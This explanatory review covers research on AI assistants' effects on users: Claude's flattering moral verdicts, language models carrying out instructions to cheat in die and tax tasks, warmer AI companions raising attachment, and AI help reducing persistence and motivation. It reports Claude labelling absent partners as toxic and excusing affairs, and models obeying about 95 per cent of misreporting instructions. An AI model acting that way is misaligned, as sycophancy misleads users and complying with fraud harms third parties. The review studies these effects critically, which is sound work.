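Severe cases are rare, but if people used a service as they use Claude, a hundred million conversations a day would include about 48,000 with severe potential to distort value judgements. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, although a chart on Anthropic's page shows a figure closer to 9.5 per cent. The rate was about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations.

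In conversations where Claude had moderate or severe potential to distort users' value judgements, it was most often judging someone's character. Users asked about partners, parents and colleagues, and Claude called these people toxic, narcissistic or manipulative after hearing only the user's side. In one group of conversations, people asked whether their affairs were justified, and Claude described their spouses as emotionally dead and the affairs as a choice of authenticity. In another, people asked about family members and then made decisions such as cutting off contact. One user told Claude that it was "better at the moral math". Nearly all of these users had asked Claude for a judgement, and few disputed it.

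Conversations involving false beliefs tended to escalate, as users built further claims on each one Claude confirmed, whereas people who wanted moral verdicts mostly kept asking about the same situation. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgement and that Claude went along with it, so making models less sycophantic would solve only part of the problem.

The ratings for value judgements miss much of the flattery that Cheng and colleagues studied. Under the rating instructions, a conversation does not count if Claude only approves of a judgement the user has already made, because the values are the user's own. It counts if Claude adds verdicts of its own, for instance that the user's brother is incapable of caring about anyone. The man who describes the row and is told that anyone would have snapped could therefore lose his reason to apologise without appearing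 in these figures. The rate of handed-over verdicts can be low even when the rate of flattery is high.

### Why the study could hardly find changed values

Sharma and colleagues detected no conversation among the 1.5 million in which a value judgement had actually become distorted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720) and signs of actions that conflicted with the user's values in 0.018 per cent (about 270).

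A distorted value judgement usually leaves no trace in a transcript, whereas regret over sending a message that Claude wrote is easy to recognise. A man who accepts that his brother is selfish, and comes to believe that family ties deserve less weight, has nothing to complain about by his new standards. If he realises years later that he lost something, he is unlikely to reopen the old conversation to say so. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they would also have missed someone who returned the following week with different priorities. They had no record of what users valued beforehand.

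The detector was largely untested. For beliefs and actions, the researchers refined their instructions until the model's answers agreed with their own on a handful of known cases. They could not find a known case for value judgements, so they could not check whether the detector would recognise one. It did flag some conversations in a separate collection that users had rated, but the paper reports only how those users voted, not what had happened to them. The zero in the main sample is therefore very weak evidence of how often Claude changes people's values.

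The other measurements also have limits. All the conversations came from one company's product, and two of the four researchers worked for that company. People who use other chatbots mainly for companionship or personal advice might hand over moral questions more often than Claude's users, who do a lot of programming. Claude also judged its own conversations. If it shares a weakness with the model it is judging, such as too much confidence in the language of therapy, it could mistake a contestable verdict for good advice.

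The researchers checked the model's ratings against those of one person, who labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The two agreed exactly 74 per cent of the time and came within one step of each other 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy because each scale has only four steps. A model that always answered "mild" would come within one step of every label except "severe". Small errors also matter because conversations with mild potential to distort value judgements were about three times as common as moderate ones. Rating even a modest share of the mild ones one step too high would noticeably inflate the moderate count. The first filter has the opposite effect, since in a separate test it discarded about 12 per cent of conversations with moderate or severe potential. The figures are good enough to show that verdict-seeking is much more common in some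 topics than others, but not to give a precise rate.

### What users and preference models approve of

Anthropic keeps conversations for longer when users have given them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 of these conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in the same way. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. People were discussing risky topics more often, but the share also rose within those topics.

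The researchers could not say why. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users also have less reason to rate conversations about code as models make fewer obvious mistakes, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of rated conversations even if people used Claude in the same way as before.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval fell well below average where there were signs that a value judgement or an action had actually been distorted. Anthropic describes this as a gap between how people feel at the time and how they feel afterwards. But the detector counted expressions of regret among these signs, so low ratings in those cases were almost guaranteed. People who had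 adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them kept giving high ratings.

High approval could mean that people enjoy being told what to think, which Sharma and colleagues consider possible, or that a clear answer often helps. The votes do not separate these explanations, because each vote applied to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

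The researchers also tested whether a preference model, which scores answers during training, encourages an assistant to give verdicts. They had Claude write 360 conversations that could prompt a disempowering reply, for example because the user asks what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The preference model picked the reply it scored highest from batches of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among those picked would rise with batch size if the model favoured them and fall if it penalised them.

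The share hardly changed. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither reproduced users' apparent liking for disempowering replies nor corrected for it. However, the test used artificial conversations, and the model that judged the replies was unreliable. It sometimes gave the same advice a higher score because the reply added that the user knew best, though saying so may do little to help people think for themselves.

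### Handing over the act

Some users hand over their actions as well as their judgement. Sharma and colleagues found people who asked Claude what to write before nearly every message to someone they were attracted to. Claude gave them the wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Those who later regretted such messages said things like "it wasn't me". Someone who wants to do something wrong can find this distance from their own actions convenient.

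Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a standard measure of cheating. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by reporting higher numbers. When 597 people took part in the first study, about 95 per cent of those who reported their own rolls were honest. The others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

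- About 75 per cent were honest when they had to specify what the machine should report for each possible roll.
- About 50 per cent were honest when they chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from.
- Only about 15 per cent were honest when they set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

The results were similar in a second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate and about half did. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's wish to think of themselves as honest. It is hard to feel honest while typing an instruction to report a six whenever the die shows a one, but easier when turning a dial towards profit and leaving the details to the machine.

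Delegating seems to have given people an easier excuse to cheat rather than changed their values. In the first study, the researchers assigned people to the different methods at random, so those who used the dial should have cared about honesty as much, on average, as those who reported their own rolls. The dial is unlikely to have changed their values in the few minutes before they used it. It may also have made cheating look permitted, because profit was one of its ordinary settings. In later experiments, people tried both doing a task and delegating it, and 74 per cent said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. The experiments measured what people asked for, so they cannot show whether a year of such excuses would make someone care less about honesty.

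Delegating to a machine did not always make people less honest than delegating to a person. When participants wrote instructions for the die task in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, the difference was small. On average, people told machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents to declare 85 per cent.

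The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out between about 25 and 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most, while general reminders about fairness reduced it less. Newer models may behave differently. But someone who asks a colleague to falsify figures risks a refusal and an awkward conversation, and may reconsider as a result. An obedient machine removes that reason to reconsider, much as a flattering one does.

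### When it is reasonable to defer

Nobody works out every moral question alone. A new nurse may be right to follow a senior colleague on what to tell a dying patient's family before she can explain why it is kind. People in a quarrel have good reason to distrust their own view of it, which is why they ask outsiders. A woman whose partner has told her for years that she is oversensitive may need an assistant to tell her plainly that he is mistreating her, not just ask what she values in a relationship.

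Sharma and colleagues allow for some of this. They do not count reassurance in an acute crisis as a distortion or regard deference as harmful in itself. But they also hold that each person must discover their own values, so an assistant risks disempowering people whenever it substitutes its judgement for theirs, even with good intentions. A defender of deference can reply that the man who fell out with his brother already has the relevant value, because he wants to treat his brother fairly. If he knows that he is a poor judge of his own conduct, asking a better judge is a way of acting on that value. On this view, people in some of the conversations counted as risky were acting sensibly. Some of the partners whom Claude called abusive presumably were abusive, and the researchers could not tell which.

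The defence depends on the adviser being a better judge, and flattery undermines that. Imagine that 200 people each ask an assistant about a quarrel, and that half of them were in the right. Suppose the assistant sides with 90 of the 100 who were right and, at the rate Cheng and colleagues found for the Reddit disputes, with 51 of the 100 who were wrong. Of the 141 people it tells they were right, 90 were, or 64 per cent, which is not much better than the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. Of the 59 it tells they were wrong, 49 were, or 83 per cent. People who consult a flattering assistant should therefore give its criticism more weight than its approval, even though they enjoy the approval more.

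There is little evidence on whether following an assistant's advice leaves people better off. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but that the advice did not improve their well-being. The trial covered personal advice in general, and well-being is a poor measure of moral advice because doing the right thing, such as apologising, can make a person miserable.

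Even a reliable adviser can't completely replace a person's own judgement. Landes and colleagues worry that people who merely defer learn nothing. This worry applies most to people who defer every time, because they lose the ability to notice when the adviser is wrong. The nurse will eventually have to handle a family her senior colleague has never met. Deferring occasionally, on a question where the adviser has a good record and gives reasons the person can examine, carries much less of this risk than asking about every message and every visit.

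The man with the estranged brother can also test the assistant by describing the row again in a new conversation, this time as his brother would tell it, and asking who was in the wrong. If the assistant now sides with the brother, its first verdict depended on who was asking and gives the man no reason to think he was right.

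## Wanting AI company after the pleasure fades

In the experiments on quarrels, people who got approval from a chatbot rated it more highly and were more eager to use it again. People often go back to something because they enjoy it, but they can also keep seeking an experience they enjoy less and less.

Suppose a bus driver who lives alone starts talking to an AI companion, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation, after his late shifts. At first he laughs at its jokes and goes to bed in a better mood. Six months later he finds the conversations predictable, but he still opens the app as soon as he sits down and feels flat when he closes it. He has stopped ringing his sister at weekends, though he would still say she matters far more to him than the app.

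### How wanting and liking come apart

Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the drive to seek it "wanting". In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Robinson and Berridge describe the experiments that led them to separate the two. Researchers measure liking in an animal by watching its face. Rats, monkeys and human infants all lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Researchers measure wanting by observing whether the animal goes after a reward and how much it consumes.

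In the 1980s, most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced pleasure. But rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas still licked their lips as usual, a sign of liking, when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing any more signs of liking it. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, may be apathetic towards rewards but give normal ratings to the taste of a milkshake.

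Wanting and liking usually go together because people learn to want what they enjoy. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"* explains that enjoying something makes the cues that come before it attractive. The driver enjoyed his first conversations, so seeing the app or sitting down after work began to trigger an urge to talk. This learning is useful because it leads people back to food and company.

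In vulnerable people, taking a drug repeatedly, with breaks in between, makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues. This change can last for years, and it makes them want the drug more without liking it more. They may not notice the urge. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel or another button for salt water. They insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

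Nobody has shown that talking to a chatbot changes the brain in this way, and even among people who try heroin, only 25 to 40 per cent become addicted. But wanting can also outlast liking in a milder way, if an experience loses its novelty but the urge learned from its early pleasure remains.

That would be a change in motivation even if no disorder followed. The driver goes to work, sleeps well and could delete the app. But he used to open it because he expected to enjoy it, and now he opens it in response to a cue, so how he spends his evenings is now a poor guide to what he enjoys. It may also be a poor guide to what he values. *An immediate danger from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions the worry that AI companions will weaken people's motivation to form human connections. The post also suggests distinguishing temptation from a real change of priorities by asking whether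 people would agree to have the temptation removed. If the driver would welcome a limit on his use of the app, he probably still values his sister's company as much as he did.

### A month with a warmer or colder model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of whether AI company has this effect. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

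All participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that the researchers had adjusted with a steering vector. A steering vector is a list of numbers that strengthens a particular trait when added to a model's internal activity as it processes text. Multiplying the vector by a larger number strengthens the effect, and multiplying it by a negative number pushes the model towards the opposite trait.

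The researchers varied relationship-seeking, a trait that included humour, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. They used a steering vector with multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to extremely warm. A steering vector is harder for users to override than a written instruction. When simulated users asked the models to change their manner, steered models hardly changed, while models with only written instructions changed a lot.

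In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five versions. They also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the AI could access summaries of earlier conversations. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the month-long trial.

| Rating | Difference in points out of 100 |
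|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful the AI was, whole month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warmer versions therefore lost most of their advantage in how engaging people found them, but by the end of the month they had made people more inclined to seek AI company. Companies that train a model on ratings of single conversations would see the early advantage but miss its decline.

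Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek companionship were highest at the moderate warmth setting of 0.5 and lower at 1, perhaps because people found the warmest version excessive for a machine. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own at 0.28. This figure is rough because an AI model scored the replies, but it suggests that ordinary assistants were already closer to 0.5, where the effects were strongest, than to neutral.

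The warmer versions did not leave people in better psychological health than the colder ones. People's mood after a conversation was about 2.5 points higher with the warmer versions, but this benefit shrank over the month. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Users of the warmer and colder versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

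### Whether this was wanting

Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting had begun to separate from liking, but their measures differ from those in the research on dopamine. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean an urge set off by cues, and omit the marks when they mean an ordinary conscious desire. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people how much they agreed with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". A person can be sad that something is over without feeling an urge to get it back. The intention to seek companionship is closer to conscious desire, and people can be wrong about what they will do.

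Participants also had little chance to show wanting as a rat does, by going after the reward. They followed a fixed schedule for pay, so the researchers could not observe who would have come back without being asked. The main behavioural measure came at the end, when participants could finish immediately or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI.

In the month-long trial, 44 per cent said goodbye, and they reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than the others did. How often people said goodbye did not differ significantly overall between the warmer and colder versions. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version, but also fairly common with the coldest. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 per cent felt more negative about it afterwards. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session,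 but this comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

The timing of people's sadness about the conversations ending also weakens the claim that wanting kept growing as liking declined. The sadness rose over the month, but mainly in the last week, just before people lost access. They may have been reacting to the approaching end, or even to the end of paid work, without having wanted the conversations more each week. This doesn't explain why people with warmer versions were sadder on average, since everyone's access ended.

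The decline in liking was small, too. At the reported rates of change, people rated the warmer versions about 3 points out of 100 less engaging by the end of the month, and the colder versions nearly 4 points more engaging. More than half of the narrowing of the gap between them therefore came from the rise in the colder versions' ratings.

Kirk and colleagues also classified 23 per cent of individual participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one. However, they counted any upward or downward trend, even a slight one. Wanting rose in 68 per cent of people and liking fell in 41 per cent. If the two trends had been unrelated, about 28 per cent of people would have shown both. Only 23 per cent did, so wanting and liking still tended to move together.

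A long friendship can also become less exciting while the friends miss each other more. Kirk and colleagues reply that people in good friendships also feel increasingly understood, whereas participants felt less understood by the AI over the month, and this decline was faster with the warmer versions. That is a reasonable argument against treating the attachment as ordinary friendship, but it does not show that the attachment was compulsive.

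The evidence is stronger that warmer AI made people sadder to stop and more inclined to seek AI company, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. It is less clear how long that inclination lasts. People in the month-long trial stated their intentions on the last day, but people in the other trial stated theirs about a month after their only session, when warmth no longer made a detectable difference. The effect in the month-long trial may have come from repeated sessions, or it may have had less time to fade.

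In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks later, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had used Replika again without being paid to, while 40 of 65 in the word-game group said they had played the games again. Most people assigned a companion therefore did not want it enough to continue. People who seek out a companion for themselves may respond differently.

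### Whether AI company replaces the wish for human company

People find company rewarding in itself, and an AI can provide something like it at any hour without getting tired or needing anything in return. This could weaken someone's motivation to see other people. A driver who talks to a chatbot has less time to ring his sister, the chatbot may relieve the loneliness that used to prompt the call, and his sister may start to seem slow or demanding by comparison. Talking to the chatbot could also have the opposite effect, by making him more confident in conversation or reminding him of what he is missing.

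*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, then 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, though the correlation was modest (about −0.15). People who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

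This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but people with few chances to see others may also turn to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with people only at the second survey, so they could not check whether chatbot use or less time with people came first. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had dropped out by then, and heavy users were less likely to return. Time spent with people is also an uncertain measure of how much someone wants company, because a lonely person may want it badly and have nobody to see.

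Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year to test whether chatbot use precedes loneliness or follows it. People who increased their social use of chatbots were later lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant change in connection. Folk told 404 Media that the results suggest a feedback loop but advised against calling it a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could cause both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

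Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI company relieves loneliness as well as human company does. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that AI company worked about as well as interacting with another person. In a trial described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-term university students each spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, told 404 Media that people do feel better straight after talking to an AI, so the length of the experiment may explain some of the difference in results.

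If an AI relieves loneliness only briefly, the wish for company should return. Guingrich and Graziano's trial gives some support for this. After one week and after two, people who chatted with Replika reported more desire for connection than those who played word games, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week, and the researchers found no effect on loneliness or on the quality of people's social lives. But they asked whether people wanted "someone to talk to", support or company at that moment, without specifying that it should come from a human, so someone who wanted to return to the chatbot could have scored highly.

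Guingrich and Graziano also cite a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which people who used chatbots socially came to like spending time with others more. Neither trial found that using a chatbot reduced the wish for company.

The clearest evidence of a shift away from people comes from a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the following changes.

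| Assigned topic | Would choose a human | Would choose an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% to 72.3% | 31.6% to 43.2% |
| Open | 80.5% to 75.1% | 24.9% to 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 83.1% to 81.6% | 20.2% to 19.0% |

The share of people choosing a human fell significantly more in the personal group than in the impersonal group. The open group's fall was not significantly larger than the impersonal group's, but its rise in choosing an AI was. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, a general change in mood or season cannot explain these differences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that this shift can happen to people who never sought a companion. For example, someone who wants help with a tense email may start complaining about a colleague, find the reply comforting and bring the next problem to the AI too.

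However, nearly three-quarters of the personal group still said they would choose a human. The question also covered only conversations about personal issues, and someone who takes their worries to ChatGPT may want to have dinner with friends as much as ever. The researchers recorded whom people said they would choose but did not record whom they actually turned to.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report that participants in the same trial socialised very slightly less on average by the end, and that those who spent more time with ChatGPT socialised less than the others. But every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could have caused the overall decline. Participants also chose how long to talk, so those already withdrawing from others may have talked to ChatGPT for longer.

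Two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that talking to a person can make people less inclined to choose AI company. Participants chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, but the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. Both kinds of partner had instructions to be supportive. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues describe this as evidence that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one again.

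The participants' first choices suggest that most of the gap between the groups came from the conversations with people. About 68 per cent of those who talked to the AI had wanted an AI from the start, and that share hardly changed after the conversation. Among those who talked to a person, the share choosing an AI fell from about 62 per cent to 45.5 per cent. The questions before and after the conversation were not identical, and nobody checked whether the shift lasted beyond the session. Expecting a human listener to be judgmental was one of the strongest predictors of choosing an AI, and after five minutes with a stranger, participants found human listeners much less judgmental than they had expected.

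## Effects on effort, persistence and interest in the work

The furniture designer who left her evening sketching to an assistant had kept her values but lost some of her intrinsic motivation. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* describes intrinsic motivation as doing something for its own sake, out of interest or pleasure. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that it grows when people feel that they choose what they do (autonomy), that they are good at it (competence) and that they are close to others (relatedness). An assistant could strengthen or weaken autonomy and competence. It can help a beginner feel capable, or take over the part of the work that used to make her feel that way.

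### How instant answers could weaken the will to work

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, propose that people who see tasks finished in seconds change their idea of how long a task should take. To a designer, an hour of sketching then feels long, although sketching is no harder than before. She uses the assistant more, and her expectations shift further. People do overestimate how much time AI saves. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), AI help made every task feel less effortful but sped up only a few. On one question, participants expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but it slowed them down by nearly two.

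Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who rarely struggle through a problem alone don't find out what they are capable of. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) similarly argues that when a student has AI write an email and gets a warm reply, the student learns that the system writes good emails but gains no confidence in their own writing. One programming student interviewed for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) expected to "probably fail" without AI, but also thought that working without it would make success more likely.

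A third possibility is that people care less about work that doesn't feel like theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), an experiment with 176 people, found that AI assistance made writing less work but weakened the writers' sense that the text was their own. This may not matter for an email, which is finished once it is sent, but a personal goal is useful only if the person acts on it. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), Chi, Rietsche and colleagues asked 470 people to reflect on their past year. Some then wrote three goals for themselves, while the others received goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The model's goals were more specific and measurable, but people felt less committed to them. Two weeks later, 46.6 per cent of those with AI-written goals had acted on at least two, compared with 72.8 per cent of those who had written their own.

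This difference in behaviour is large, and because participants were randomly assigned, the method of writing the goals probably caused it. Ownership is a less certain explanation, because Chi and colleagues measured people's sense of ownership but did not vary it separately. The participants with AI-written goals also had no part in the final wording, whereas many people who use an assistant would edit its suggestions.

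### Three experiments on giving up

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans to test whether people give up sooner after using AI. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and left participants to work on the last three problems alone. The control group never had AI. Everyone could press a button to skip a problem and received the same pay regardless of their answers.

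The AI group solved far fewer of the final problems and skipped more of them, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying. This rule and an attention check removed 3 per cent of the AI group and 26 per cent of the control group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

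The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the AI. The third, with 201 people, used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table shows the results for the final three questions in each experiment, with the last column calculated by subtraction.

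| Experiment | Solved (AI v control) | Skipped (AI v control) | Tried but wrong, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 57% v 74% | 20% v 11% | 23% v 15% |
| Second, fractions | 71% v 77% | 10% v 7% (not significant) | 19% v 16% |
| Third, reading | 76% v 89% | 8% v 1% | 16% v 10% |

The evidence that people performed worse without AI is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more. The reading experiment found a clear difference in skipping, but it had few participants. After exclusions, the AI group had 85 members, who skipped about 20 questions in total. Seven people skipping all three questions could account for that total.

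In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications skipped 5 per cent. Liu and colleagues warn that asking for answers did not necessarily cause this difference, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who wanted to finish quickly would have asked for answers early on and skipped problems later, even if the AI had no effect on them.

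The groups had done about equally well on the opening problems, but people skipped so few of these that the test could hardly show who gave up easily. One result also suggests that the groups differed from the start. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the control group, although neither group had relied on the AI.

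### What a skipped problem shows

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem gains little by guessing, so people who had learned less would also skip more. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped about 47 per cent of the problems it failed to solve, and the control group skipped about 42 per cent. In the second, the figures were about 34 and 30 per cent. People who had used AI for fractions may therefore have skipped more mainly because they could solve fewer problems. Skill explains less of the difference in the reading experiment, where the figures were about 33 and 9 per cent.

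Skipping saved time and didn't reduce participants' pay, so those who kept trying did so out of interest, pride or a sense of obligation to the researchers. Skipping is therefore a reasonable measure of how much effort people will make without a reward, but a poor guide to whether they would give up on a mortgage application or a novel they had always wanted to write. Some participants may also have skipped because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool without warning, whereas the control group lost only a sidebar that contained nothing new.

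### Losing skill and losing motivation

Losing motivation is different from losing skill. The designer might sketch as well as ever but no longer feel like doing it, or she might still be eager to sketch but have got worse at it. Either loss can lead to the other, since people who stop practising get worse, and work that has become harder is less inviting.

Much of the research on AI and learning measures only skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, unsupervised students spent less time on maths problems that AI can easily answer, and later remembered less in supervised tests. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which experienced endoscopists detected fewer adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel, when they worked without AI after months of using it. Those doctors may have been as keen as before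 to find adenomas.

Maier and colleagues also ran an experiment on fractions with 704 British adults. People who had practised with an assistant solved 62 per cent of the problems in a later test without it, compared with 65 per cent for those who had practised alone. The difference was not significant, and the two groups reported similar mental effort on the test. However, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The assistant also gave complete answers only when explicitly asked, which fewer than 40 per cent of participants ever did, and participants knew beforehand that they would be tested without it. The researchers did not include skipping as an outcome, so the result is mainly about skill.

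In another experiment, reported in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people working with computer code needed more mental effort after losing their AI assistant than people who had worked alone from the start. The extra effort could discourage someone from continuing, although needing more effort is not the same as being less willing to make it.

### Boredom after working with AI

Wu and colleagues (2025) measured motivation more directly in four studies with more than 3,500 people, described in the article *Research* (reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership). Participants did a work task, such as drafting an email or brainstorming, with or without AI, and then did a different task without it. Among those who had used AI, intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11 per cent and boredom rose by 20 per cent. Both stayed about the same among participants who never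 used AI.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation because the second task was different from the first. The result also suggests that the effect can spread beyond the kind of work the AI did, which Liu and colleagues' experiments did not test. The simplest explanation from self-determination theory doesn't fit well. Participants felt less in control while using AI and regained that feeling when they went back to working alone, which should have made them more motivated. Contrast may be a better explanation, since doing all of the second task could have seemed dull after the AI had done the hard part of the first.

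If so, the effect might disappear after a short break. Wu and colleagues warn of burnout and lower job satisfaction, but an average change in how people feel as they move between tasks is weak evidence of either. The boredom measure also relied on self-report, and people can be bored by a task and still do it conscientiously.

### Classrooms, workplaces and two weeks without AI

People often say AI makes them more motivated. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), a survey of students in the humanities and social sciences, 65 per cent reported more motivation for active learning and 12.6 per cent reported less. But in the field study *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), developers' average rating of whether AI improved motivation was neutral, and nearly half disagreed that it made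 work more fulfilling.

The people surveyed were describing life with AI available, so their answers don't contradict Wu and colleagues' findings. A student may be more willing to start an essay because ChatGPT will help, but less willing than before to write one alone.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly assigned 211 American undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without access to AI, in up to 35 minutes. Those with access rated the work 11 per cent more enjoyable, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the later gain was also not quite significant. Some students broke the rules of the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the immediate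 gain. Both groups spent about the same time on the task, but those with AI spent more of it reading and searching and less of it writing. Enjoyment and the drive to continue can change separately, as they can with AI companions, and the experiment did not test whether students would choose to study the topic further.

Using AI for work-like tasks does not always harm later performance without it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants analysed a problem with or without AI, then answered follow-up questions about it without AI. Less educated participants kept a modest part of the benefit after losing access, and there was no evidence that earlier AI use harmed anyone's performance.

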